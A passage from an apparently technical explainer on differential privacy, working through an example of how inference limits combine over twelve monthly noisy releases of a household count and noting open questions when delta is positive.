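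For repeated releases, the formula b × ε + a(b) gives a lower limit than adding up the limits for each release. What the remaining records reveal about the secret doesn't grow with the number of releases, so a(b) counts only once. Suppose the study publishes its count of participating houses every month for a year, each time with fresh noise of scale 24. Each release limits inference to 0.5, and adding these limits gives 6. But the twelve releases together satisfy ordinary differential privacy with ε = 12/24 = 0.5. If the b records are the protected house and its two next-door neighbours, b × ε is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The rest of the street adds 1.0, so the limit for the whole year is about 2.5.

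These conversions all assume that δ is zero. Bai and colleagues expect similar results to hold for a positive δ but have not proved them, and Hehir and colleagues leave the same question open for networks. Models trained with DP-SGD always need a positive δ. Some versions of Pufferfish allow a positive δ or something similar, but they require the data holder to analyse all the releases jointly.
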